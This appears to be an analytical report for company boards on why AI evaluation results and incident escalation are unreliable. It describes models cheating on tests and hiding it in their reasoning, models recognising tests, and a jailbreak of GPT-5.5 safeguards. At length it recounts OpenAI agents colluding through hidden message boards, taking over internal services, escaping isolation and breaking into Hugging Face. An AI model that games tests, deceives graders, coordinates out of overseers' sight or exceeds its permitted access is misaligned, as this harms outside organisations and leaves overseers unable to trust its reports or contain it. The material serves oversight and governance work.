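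According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest figure puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The highest, 270 hours, is nearly seven working weeks. The middle figure is about nine working days, but the top of its interval is more than five working years. A director who also saw the interval would realise that they could conclude very little from the estimate.

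An example with invented numbers shows how much the scoring rule can change a result. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails two and cheats on five. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure and 80% if it counts as success. If the testers leave out the five tasks where it cheated, the rate is three out of five, or 60%. Testers who count cheating as failure assume that the model could not have done those five tasks honestly, while those who count it as success assume that it could. Testers who leave the tasks out assume that the remaining ones are typical, but METR lost all its data on several of its most informative long tasks this way.

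METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. Based on the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had shared, it judged that Sol was not significantly more capable than the best existing models and had not reached OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. A board that saw only the 11.3 hours would probably have reached the same conclusion, but by relying on a figure that METR did not consider robust. METR's judgement was also less independent than it looks, since OpenAI supplied part of the evidence and had the right to review the post before publication. METR states that the review did not change its conclusions.

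### How testers find cheating, and how much it matters

METR's experience with Sol was unusual only in degree. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that every model the institute checked tried to cheat. In the institute's cyber tests, a model has to find a string of characters hidden in a simulated computer system while staying within set limits. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates for the five models, from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The true rates may be higher, because the institute found the attempts with an automated monitor that may have missed some.

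Testers cannot rely on the model to report what it did. When the institute asked, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their chain of thought was not much more reliable. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning at all for 87% of its cheating actions, and Sol's reasoning gave no sign of a forbidden action in 40% of cases. Institute staff therefore read transcripts before the institute publishes a score. The institute believes no undetected cheating has inflated its published results, but it can't be certain.

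Marking answers wrong because a model reached them by unintended routes sometimes barely changes its score. After releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic found three more such answers on BrowseComp, a test of web research. Marking them wrong lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. In a version of the test that used several agents, Anthropic found 11 suspect answers, removed the leaks and ran those questions again. The model still got eight right. The sample is small, but it suggests that a model that cheats can often do the task honestly too, so METR's usual rule may understate what Sol can do.

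Corrections like these can also matter for decisions a board has already made. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards and testing, built a tool to search its past evaluation transcripts for cheating. A developer that does the same should tell its board about any past score that changes.

### Weak elicitation

Testers who do not try hard enough will underestimate a model, by an amount that can differ between models. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The score, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. Earlier researchers had asked every model the same five questions, but *EvalDetectBench* searched a list of 20 for the set of up to five that worked best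 with each model.

The fixed questions understated the models' ability by up to 0.08. GPT-5.4 did about as well with either method, while other models did better with questions chosen for them. Using identical prompts here favoured whichever model they happened to suit, although it would look like a fair comparison in a review paper.

The number of attempts matters as well, since a real attacker can keep trying. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* relays OpenAI's figures for SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks on the first attempt and 68.7% within four, while Astra went from 88.0% to 99.2%. A director who saw only the first-attempt figures could not have worked out the others. If Sol had had the same 55.9% chance of success on every task and every attempt, it would have solved about 96% within four attempts,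 since the chance of failing all four would be 0.441⁴, or about 4%. Sol evidently failed some tasks every time, and only repeated runs could show how many.

Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that outside testers often can't run large tests in the time available because they share a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly reach its usage limits.

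### A different model, or different safeguards

An evaluation result applies to the version that the testers had. In April 2026, UK AISI found a "universal jailbreak", a way of getting round the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, after six hours of expert work. OpenAI then changed the safeguards and said its own outside testing campaigns had confirmed that the launch version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak they had verified. But UK AISI could not properly test the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). A board considering the launch would have had to rely on OpenAI's assurance about the new safeguards, because the independent result covered only the old ones.

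The model can also change after testing. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), OpenAI gave outside assessors early checkpoints of GPT-5 Thinking. Early access gives testers more time, but further training can add abilities or alter behaviour, so someone has to repeat at least the most important tests on the final version.

Sometimes developers deliberately test a configuration other than the one they plan to release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives scores for the model without the product's safeguards, because the company wants the model to behave acceptably even without them. These scores may make the product look more dangerous than it is. A board needs results for both configurations, because the bare model's abilities indicate what is at stake if the safeguards fail, while tests of the whole product indicate how likely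 they are to fail. OpenAI did better when it gave METR both the final checkpoint of Sol and what it called a "railfree" version to evaluate.

### Broken and leaked questions

SWE-bench Pro is a set of programming tasks taken from real software projects. A model has to write code for a new feature, and hidden tests check whether the code works. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

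OpenAI first used an automated filter to pick out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated each one, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of all tasks. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each suspicious task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. Some tests required details that were missing from the instructions, so correct code failed. Some instructions left out requirements or pointed to the wrong behaviour. Other tests checked so little that incomplete code passed.

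The top-scoring model passed about 587 tasks (80.3%), but the engineers considered only 482 sound, so at least 105 of its passes must have been on tasks they called broken. Loose tests can explain some of these passes, since that was the fault the engineers chose most often for about 69 tasks (9.4% of the total). To pass the rest, the model would have had to meet demands that were missing from the instructions or contradicted them, which it could do by guessing well or by having seen the answers. The forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, which reports a separate audit that judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable, suggests that models had to guess what the software maintainers wanted or had memorised the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because models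 were copying solutions from the projects' change histories.

In February, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) advised developers to switch from SWE-bench Verified to SWE-bench Pro because the older test was increasingly contaminated, meaning that its questions or answers had appeared in training data. OpenAI withdrew that advice in July. Both tests bear on release decisions, because OpenAI tracks coding ability under its Preparedness Framework. A board watching scores on either test would have seen a smooth rise and had no reason to suspect that a third of the questions on the newer one might be bad.

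### Tests that strong models have outgrown

Strong models now score highly on routine cyber tests, and Amin Karbasi, chief AI scientist at Cisco, told Axios there was "a crisis in benchmarking". OpenAI dropped two older tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file to try to take control of an agent, from the Astra system card because recent models were already scoring near the maximum on them.

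A perfect score on a test of dangerous abilities gives only a lower bound on how capable a model is. In the OpenAI figures relayed by noze, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit security flaws, but 39.0% on a version dated June to August 2026. A board could not have learned from the 100% score how much further Astra's ability went, while the newer version left room to measure the next model as well.

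When scores are near the top of a scale, failure rates are more informative than success rates. In OpenAI's tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections, up from 96.23% for Sol. The score rose by less than four points, but the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, about one-eighteenth of the earlier rate. That is a big difference for an agent that reads thousands of web pages a day.

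Harder tests are expensive to build. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a realistic new cyber test would require buying unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with foreign governments. A company may therefore keep using a test that has become too easy for its models because it already has that test.

### Models that recognise a test

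If a model behaves well because it knows it is being tested, its good results are weak evidence of how it will behave in use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model takes a forbidden action in 2% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test, and that it recognises 90% of tests. In 500 test runs, the testers would expect to see one forbidden action instead of ten, and could easily see none.

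Recent models are fairly good at telling a test from real use when asked. Li and colleagues measured AUROCs from 0.76 to 0.89 across 12 models, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial families they tested. These results don't establish that models make this distinction unprompted or change their behaviour as a result.

Evidence is mixed on how much test awareness affects a model's behaviour. *EvalDetectBench* cites experiments in which researchers suppressed a model's internal signals of test awareness and its safety-related behaviour changed. But *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study in which compliance rates differed by more than 1% between the contexts compared for only five of 25 models, and another in which stated awareness had a limited effect. The distortion may be small for most models so far, but a board would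 want to know whether its own model is an exception.

Counting how often a model mentions being tested is a poor way to measure whether it can recognize tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared what six openly available models wrote with signals inside them. At least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness, although the internal signals did distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones. The two measures barely agreed on individual prompts. The internal signals were imperfect, so this does not prove that a model recognized a test it didn't mention. Similarly, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned tests less often than its predecessor, but Anthropic conceded, in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, that the model could often tell tests from real use without saying so. A review board that saw only how often the model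 mentioned tests could have concluded that its awareness had fallen when it may not have.

Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, declined to give a formal assessment of that model. Heidari and colleagues attribute this to a rate of stated awareness high enough to make the results unreliable. Such a refusal is useful to a board if the board's papers list the assessment as missing rather than leave it out. Forkast reports that Apollo found awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples when the model reasoned at length. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to Astra's system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability.

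Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassured METR, because OpenAI had noticed and reported the cheating, and would probably have noticed worse. If a later model showed far fewer faults, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to hide them. A board therefore cannot tell from a falling count of incidents alone whether a model's behaviour has improved.

### Days instead of weeks

Most of these faults take time to find. Staff have to read transcripts, rerun tests and check suspicious questions, and they may have only days. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It had reached this conclusion the previous night, based on expert assessments and evaluations of Astra over "the past few days".

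Acting quickly was right in this case because the conclusion led to tighter controls. A board should be slower to accept a reassuring result from rushed testing, since the testers may not have found the right approach yet.

There is no complete record of how long testing lasts. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists the periods that developers and testers have disclosed for outside evaluations. An AI model did much of the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so some details may be wrong.

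| Model | Outside tester | Disclosed testing period |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most serious risks and testing methods. Every period in the table is shorter. Some testers told Axios that they now get days where they used to get weeks, though the table can't establish a steady decline because the testers and their tasks differ. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release.

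Developers' own staff can start much earlier, on checkpoints made during training, so a short outside test does not mean the whole evaluation was short. But outside testers are best placed to notice what the staff have missed. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that outside testers depend on companies' goodwill for access and have to stay on good terms with them. This puts the testers in a weak position to ask for more time.

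Evaluators working in haste also miss simple mistakes. OpenAI published Astra's system card on 3 September. On 22 September it corrected the scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had set up the earlier evaluations wrongly. The error probably did not affect the decision to release, but a similar one in a cyber or biology test could have, and the board would have learned of it 19 days after the card came out, too late for the decision.

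### What a results table should show

A board cannot notice any of these problems from a single score per test. The results table in the review papers should contain at least the following.

| Item | What to record | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Version tested | Checkpoint, safeguards, test dates, and any changes before release | Results that do not apply to the product |
| Number of runs | Tasks, and attempts at each task | A good result from very few trials |
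| Uncertainty | An interval around each score | Differences that may be chance |
| Elicitation effort | Tools, prompts, reasoning settings, staff time and usage limits | A score far below the model's full ability |
| Tests dropped | Every test planned or started but not reported, with the reason | Selective reporting, or a tester who declined to give a verdict |
| Failed runs | Crashes and set-up errors, and how staff scored them | Technical faults that look like inability |
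| Cheating and test awareness | Rates found, method of detection, and the score under each scoring rule | A result that depends on one choice, as Sol's did |

The number of runs matters most when the result is zero. If a model takes no forbidden action in 20 independent runs, its true rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. After 500 such runs, the upper limit is about 0.6%. Both results would appear in a summary as "none observed".

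Reporting an interval can also stop directors from reading too much into a ranking. UK AISI caught GPT-5.4 cheating in 67 of 475 runs, or 14.1%. By a standard calculation, the true rate is probably between about 11% and 17%. Sol's rate of 12.6% is well inside that range, so a board could not conclude that OpenAI had reduced cheating from one model to the other. The range accounts for chance but not for faults such as a broken question.

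Crashed runs need their own row in the results because they can lower a score without anyone intending it. If a model succeeds in 40 of 100 runs and the software crashes in 20, the testers could report a success rate of 40% or, leaving out the crashes, 50%. On a test of dangerous abilities, the lower figure makes the model look safer. Directors who can see the 20 crashes can ask the testers to repeat those runs.

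The table would fit on one or two pages for each area of risk, and testers should already have most of the information. Staff will probably resist the row on dropped tests most, since a test they abandoned after an hour hardly seems worth reporting. A count and a one-line reason would usually be enough for that row.

### Whether caution can make up for poor data

Developers can reasonably reply that they do not need an exact measurement if they apply stronger safeguards whenever they cannot rule out danger. OpenAI did this with Astra on 7 August, when it paused internal work that did not meet the new security controls and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. These protections were in place more than three weeks before OpenAI determined, by early September, that Astra met the Critical threshold. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that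 several companies also released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

This approach works well when testers know they are uncertain. It helps much less when elicitation is weak or a model behaves well because it recognises a test, since both produce reassuring results that give nobody a reason to take precautions. Reassuring results for one model can also affect the assessment of the next. In its July 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic based its view of the risk partly on a comparison with the earlier Claude Fable 5, which it had assessed as posing very low alignment risk. If testers had missed something in Fable 5, the comparison could carry the mistake over to Opus 5.

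A company that adds safeguards because it is unsure what a model can do still has to show that the safeguards work, often in the same few days. OpenAI relied on safeguards to keep malicious users from exploiting GPT-5.5's strong cyber abilities, but UK AISI broke them in six hours and could not properly test them again before launch.

"Cannot rule out" is also vague unless the company defines it. Applied literally to Sol, it might have triggered the strictest controls, because nobody could exclude a time horizon of hundreds of hours. METR reasonably used other evidence to reach a less worrying conclusion, but a company eager to launch could use the same argument to dismiss any alarming result. Directors can limit this risk by deciding before testing how much uncertainty triggers the stronger safeguards and what evidence would be enough to lift them.

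## Which warnings reached OpenAI's leaders before the Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI's staff noticed signs of trouble at least three times before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. As far as OpenAI has disclosed, only the last sign reached the leaders responsible for handling incidents, and those leaders did not realise that agents in separate tests were sending each other messages. According to The New York Times, top executives had received a more general warning months earlier and decided to continue.

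OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which a model has to find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, but it meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. Instead, they left messages for one another in Artifactory, an internal service that supplies software packages, and found a way onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems, looking for material about the test. They ran their own code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. A model used only inside OpenAI did most of this, though GPT-5.6 Sol took part.

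### What staff saw and what they decided

The technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August gives the fullest account of who noticed what.

| Date (2026) | What was visible | Who saw it | What they decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May | The first message on the agents' message board, asking for a missing file | Nobody, as far as OpenAI has disclosed | Nothing |
| About 26 May | An agent using the message board, and instances of disallowed internet access | An internal team that OpenAI does not identify | No decision reported |
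| 27 June | An alert about scanning of the internal network, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run and its message board | On-call response staff | Advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 4–6 July | An outage of Artifactory, then evidence that agents had taken administrator control of it | Incident responders and their leaders | Took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it; the leaders did not grasp that agents were communicating |
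| 7 July | A rebuilt service with the old message board gone | OpenAI does not identify who approved the restart | Resumed cyber evaluations |
| 8–10 July | Agents back on the internet with a new message board | Nobody, as far as OpenAI has disclosed | Nothing |
| 11–13 July | The intrusion | Hugging Face, but nobody at OpenAI | Nothing at OpenAI, where the tests went on |
| 19–20 July | An alert about unusual account activity, then Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | OpenAI's security responders | Stopped the evaluation, contacted Hugging Face and linked the agents to the intrusion |

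The intrusion began on 11 July, 46 days after the late-May observation, 14 days after the June alert and six days after the discovery of 5 July. All three were timely, since OpenAI could still have stopped the tests. OpenAI made the link to Hugging Face 55 days after the late-May observation and 23 days after the June alert, but the time before the intrusion matters more for prevention. The agents had been exchanging messages for only about two weeks when the internal team noticed, so most of the delay came after somebody at OpenAI had seen the evidence.

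The table relies on OpenAI's own reconstruction, which has changed and may still be incomplete. On 5 August, two OpenAI staff members told the Black Hat security conference that the origins of the breach went back to 7 May (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months leading up to Hugging Face hack*). Three weeks later, the technical report gave 20 April as the date of the first file that agents are known to have written to Artifactory. OpenAI's agents had also turned a German programming wiki into a message board. The Next Web reported that outside researchers discovered the message board in late August, but the wiki's moderator had noticed spam there from 2 June, according to Business Today's *Thousands of OpenAI agents made 15,000 edits on German programming wiki*.

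### Where each warning stopped

OpenAI failed to detect the message of 12 May. It already had automated monitors that read models' chains of thought, but it used them mainly to check its own staff's use of coding agents, and much less during training and testing. Harry Booth, quoted in Mowshowitz's *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, wrote that models under evaluation ran on a separate system that was "not monitored by default". The lapse is forgivable, since a single request for a file would have been hard to tell from noise.

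About two weeks later, the internal team detected both the messages and the disallowed internet access, but the information did not reach the incident leaders, so the fault was probably in escalation. OpenAI has not explained how the team interpreted what it saw. If its members took the behaviour for a minor bug, the first failure was in recognising its importance. That would be understandable, because models cheat so often in tests that staff may stop treating it as notable, as NASA's engineers did with foam strikes on the space shuttle.

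Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, reported that OpenAI knew by late May that its models were reaching the internet. This wording hides the main problem for a review board, which is that one team knew but, by OpenAI's account, the people who had to decide about the tests in July did not.

The responders of 27 June knew more about the run than anyone else did before the intrusion. They understood that agents were using a message board and moving through the network, but still advised that the run could continue. The main problem was that they did not recognize this activity as a warning. ExploitGym tests hacking, so agents that scan a network can look as if they are simply doing the task. This run should have stood out because the agents were cooperating when they were meant to work alone, and were using OpenAI's own infrastructure to do it. The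 responders also seem to have missed a more serious problem, that agents had obtained administrator access to Artifactory the evening before. OpenAI reports finding this only on 5 July.

It is unclear whether authority was also a problem that day. On-call staff "advised" that the run did not need to stop, which suggests someone else could have decided otherwise, but OpenAI does not say who.

By 5 July the incident leaders were involved and had the authority to take a shared service offline. They did not have the earlier observations, so the main fault was in escalation. The June alert, eight days earlier, had concerned the same service and evaluation. OpenAI had also kept the old service's storage, so the messages were probably still there.

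Without that history, the leaders treated the episode as a software flaw. Staff closed the route the agents had used and reported the flaw to Artifactory's maker. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* acknowledges that it at first understood even the later intrusion "primarily as a security issue". The agents had learned the trick from the message board, but Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* that nobody seems to have asked how so many separate agents knew it.

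Authority looks weakest at the restart on 7 July. Rebuilding Artifactory erased the messages as a side effect, but OpenAI had trained the internal-only model while the message board existed, and its agents found another way to communicate. They were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July and had a new message board that afternoon. Leaders who believed they had fixed a software flaw had a fair reason to resume. If they had known about the messages, they would have needed evidence that the models would not start exchanging them again. OpenAI does not report that anyone had a duty to ask for such evidence before approving a restart.

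Mowshowitz came away from the Black Hat talk believing that the people who restarted the tests knew about the message board. The technical report contradicts this, saying the message board's existence was "not apparent" to the incident leaders. That phrase could mean that they never received the information, or that they had it in a file and missed its importance. A review board would want to know which happened, because the two problems have different remedies.

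OpenAI did not detect the intrusion directly. On 9 July its network controls blocked an agent's attempt to reach the internet, and the agent found another route. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. Agents attacking OpenAI's internal systems, separately from the Hugging Face intrusion, set off the alert on 19 July, so the discovery was partly luck. OpenAI then asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that it already had (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). By then Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI knew about it, according to a Reuters report relayed in Mint's *After rogue AI hack, Hugging Face CEO asks OpenAI for ‘radical transparency’*.

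OpenAI's staff acted quickly once they took an alert seriously. On 19 July they began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours after the alarm. A similar response on 27 June would have come two weeks before the intrusion.

### The emails that did reach executives

Two OpenAI employees emailed top executives months before the intrusion, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said no extra security measures followed. The New York Times published these claims on 29 September 2026, in a story that DT Next republished. Employees also told the newspaper that colleagues had raised similar concerns for months, and that the company had dismissed those concerns or acted too slowly.

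Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied that the company was committed to safety, took concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He conceded "a need to move faster" on security and said OpenAI had slowed some development. The story includes nothing specific from him about the two emails.

The reporters saw messages, which makes this better evidence than recollection alone. But the story does not give the date or the full text of the emails, and the claim that nothing changed comes from anonymous employees. If the account is right, employees noticed a weakness, understood it and told executives who had the authority to fix it, but the executives put the release date first.

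In the executives' defence, staff at a fast-growing company probably complain often about too little monitoring, and this complaint stands out only in hindsight. The emails, as described, warned of a weakness but did not report an incident. The late-May observation would have given executives a concrete example, but it seems to have stopped several levels below them. Anyone who had connected it with the emails, even in June, would have had a much stronger case for delaying the tests.

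Employees quoted in the story said that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, and that Altman was not closely involved. The story does not name the executives who answered the emails. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, called for new management and argued that the board should be liable if it did nothing. Whether the directors share the blame for what happened before July depends partly on whether anyone showed them the emails, which is not publicly known.

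### Whether the new monitor would have raised the alarm

OpenAI claims that its current chain-of-thought monitor would have paged the security team "more than a day" before the agents breached Hugging Face, had it been running. That timing is plausible, because the agents first extracted confidential data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, more than three days after they got back on the internet and about 60 hours after they started the new message board. OpenAI also found that the models were very explicit in their chains of thought about trying to deceive the software that graded them, so a monitor reading that reasoning would have had plenty of evidence to detect.

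An alarm a day before the Hugging Face breach could still have come too late to prevent the agents' first break-in at an outside organisation. About 44 hours before they reached Hugging Face's data, the agents ran code inside an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. An alarm 30 hours before they reached the data would satisfy OpenAI's claim but come about 14 hours after that first break-in.

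The claim is also weaker than it sounds because OpenAI knew what to look for. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company used hindsight from the investigation to improve its monitor's detection of the kinds of behaviour involved. That was sensible for reconstructing events, but a monitor tuned on an incident will probably do well on the same incident. It is unclear whether the monitor in OpenAI's claim includes those improvements. If it does, the result is weak evidence of how the monitor would handle a new kind of misbehaviour.

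OpenAI does not report how many false alarms the monitor raises either. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the company runs 50,000 agents a day and 10 of them do something dangerous. A monitor that catches nine of the 10 and wrongly flags 0.2% of the others would raise about 109 alarms a day, 100 of them false. At half an hour each, the false alarms would take staff 50 hours a day. Staff might start dismissing alarms quickly, which would make the monitor less useful than its 90% detection rate suggests.

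OpenAI's claim is about when the pager would have gone off, but an alert might not have led anyone to stop the tests. On 27 June a different monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the responders correctly identified the message board but let the run continue.

Later events give more reason for doubt. In September, new safeguards failed to stop OpenAI's latest model from getting onto the internet, according to the story in DT Next, and a review of past activity found other unauthorised access that had gone unnoticed. The claim about July could still be true, since the failed safeguards may not have included the monitor. A fairer test would be to run the monitor on all the transcripts from May and June, including those of well-behaved agents, and to publish the number of false alarms and the date of the first serious one. The date matters because an alarm in May would have been far more useful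 than one on 9 July.

### The new escalation rules

Under OpenAI's revised process, the system should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes when a monitor flags worrying activity. The most severe alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour, and those who respond may end the experiment. If the paged teams cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. If staff meet both 30-minute targets, a serious alert should lead to a pause within about an hour. OpenAI is also building a system to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers a page promptly.

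The second target is the bigger improvement because it shifts the burden of proof. Thiokol's engineers ended up having to show that the boosters would fail. Under OpenAI's rule, staff who want a test to continue have to show that the alarm is false, and the test stops if there is doubt.

Applied to 27 June, the rule should have paused the run, since the message board was real. But a responder could call the alarm a "false positive" on the grounds that scanning a network is normal in a hacking test. OpenAI could prevent this by stating that an alarm is genuine whenever the agents did what the monitor reported, even if staff think the behaviour was harmless.

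The 30-minute targets come with a wider protocol for misaligned behaviour. OpenAI plans to define levels of severity and the response each requires, with triggers that include attempts to get past a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. The protocol will cover problems that employees notice as well as those found by monitors, and it will specify which safety and security teams must take part. It will also clarify who has the right to make five kinds of decision:

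- pausing or ending the activity
- isolating systems
- imposing other containment measures
- coordinating notice to outside parties
- approving a restart

The last of these would have mattered most on 7 July. OpenAI does not say who will hold each right, so an outsider cannot tell whether whoever can restart a test will be independent of the team that wants the results. In August, much of the protocol was still a plan, and monitoring every workload in which a model can use tools was still a goal.

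Neither target covers activity that the monitor misses, because the time allowed under the first target starts only when the monitor flags something. The published rules also set no point at which an alert must go to the Safety Advisory Group or the directors, and they do not require staff to report a decision to let a run continue. Staff could easily produce a weekly list of serious alerts after which they kept a test going. The alert of 27 June would have appeared on that list at least a week before the intrusion. The list would not have helped with the employees' emails, since executives already had those.

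### When the review boards heard about it

OpenAI does not say in the technical report when its Safety Advisory Group or the directors' Safety and Security Committee learned of any of these events. It describes what each body does and says that the investigation and repairs "have been subject to review" through its safety governance. Teams reported regularly to executive leadership after the discovery on 20 July.

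On 27 July, *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency* (Shah, 2026) quoted an OpenAI spokesperson saying that the review was proceeding "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee". The directors on the committee were therefore involved within a week of the discovery, but nothing OpenAI has published shows that the committee knew anything before 20 July.

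Several missing facts would show whether the boards had a chance to prevent the intrusion. One is whether the Safety Advisory Group ever assessed the internal-only model, which OpenAI's framework may not have required. Others are whether anyone consulted the group about the restart on 7 July, and when the directors heard that agents had taken over an internal service. Staff formally opened the takeover as a security incident on 5 July. The directors had time to question the restart if they heard within a day or two, but not if they heard only when they learned about Hugging Face.

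The report may give no dates for either board because OpenAI wrote it while working with outside lawyers and facing official inquiries, and companies in that position seldom publish what their directors knew. The omission is still striking, because the report times the agents' actions to the minute. In the report's frankest sentence about the company's own conduct, OpenAI concedes only that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI's summary, as Mowshowitz quotes it in *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, uses "should have" instead, which admits a mistake.

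No published testimony or official finding appears to have supplied the missing dates. The outside investigators could not establish them because OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). State governments may learn more. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company in August, and other states' attorneys general have asked it to preserve internal documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. Emails and committee minutes from May to July would probably show who knew what.

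## Agent activity that no person reads

In the Hugging Face case, people at OpenAI had seen some of the warnings. But nobody sees most of what AI agents do at a developer, because agents produce far more text than staff could read. A board's incident data can therefore be incomplete even if every employee reports honestly.

### How much there is to read

In 2026, Anthropic found that its models had broken into outside organisations' systems during cyber tests. After finding a fourth breach, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts from tests, training runs and subagents (agents started by other agents). An automated scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. At five minutes per transcript, reviewing the 9.2 million would occupy more than 400 people for a year, and reviewing the full set would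 occupy about 22,000. Five minutes is optimistic, since the runs that led to the breaches each lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

The search found no other case as serious as the four breaches. This is fairly good evidence that it missed no similar break-ins, but not about other kinds of misbehaviour. The search looked for internet access, so it would have missed a model that invented data on an isolated machine. It did find the four breaches again, but Anthropic already knew what those looked like when it designed the search.

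Routine reading happens on a much smaller scale. According to Anthropic's figure, quoted in *Anthropic Risk Report* in the newsletter thezvi, researchers read about 50 agent runs a week, or roughly 2,600 a year, to monitor how the company's own staff use models.

METR examined monitoring at four companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) for the Frontier Risk Report it published in May 2026. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the monitoring systems caught many cases of harmful behaviour, but they varied in quality and could be disabled or fooled. METR also asked whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one but could not hide a large one from an active investigation. The finding about large deployments assumes that a company is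 already investigating, which requires someone to have noticed a problem. METR's evidence dates from February and March, and it expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

In late September, Mother Jones relayed an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had got past monitors and guardrails. Unnamed sources gave the figure and said that most of the results were not public and that no tangible harm was known. Many of the incidents may have happened in tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, so the total is a poor measure of danger. Someone still has to sort them, and at 50 a week, 30,000 cases would take more than 11 years. Software will have to do most of the sorting, so a board will mainly hear about the cases it ranks highest.

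### Where monitoring is thin

Anthropic uses Claude models to check a share of its internal traffic afterwards. The shares below come from *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a rud.is blog post on what Anthropic's report means for cybersecurity.

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share checked |
|---|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning, from the most common agent software | Output only | All |
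| Other output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Tool calls that might have a large effect, from the most common coding agents | Prompts and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompts and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Prompts and output | 0.02%, not consistently |

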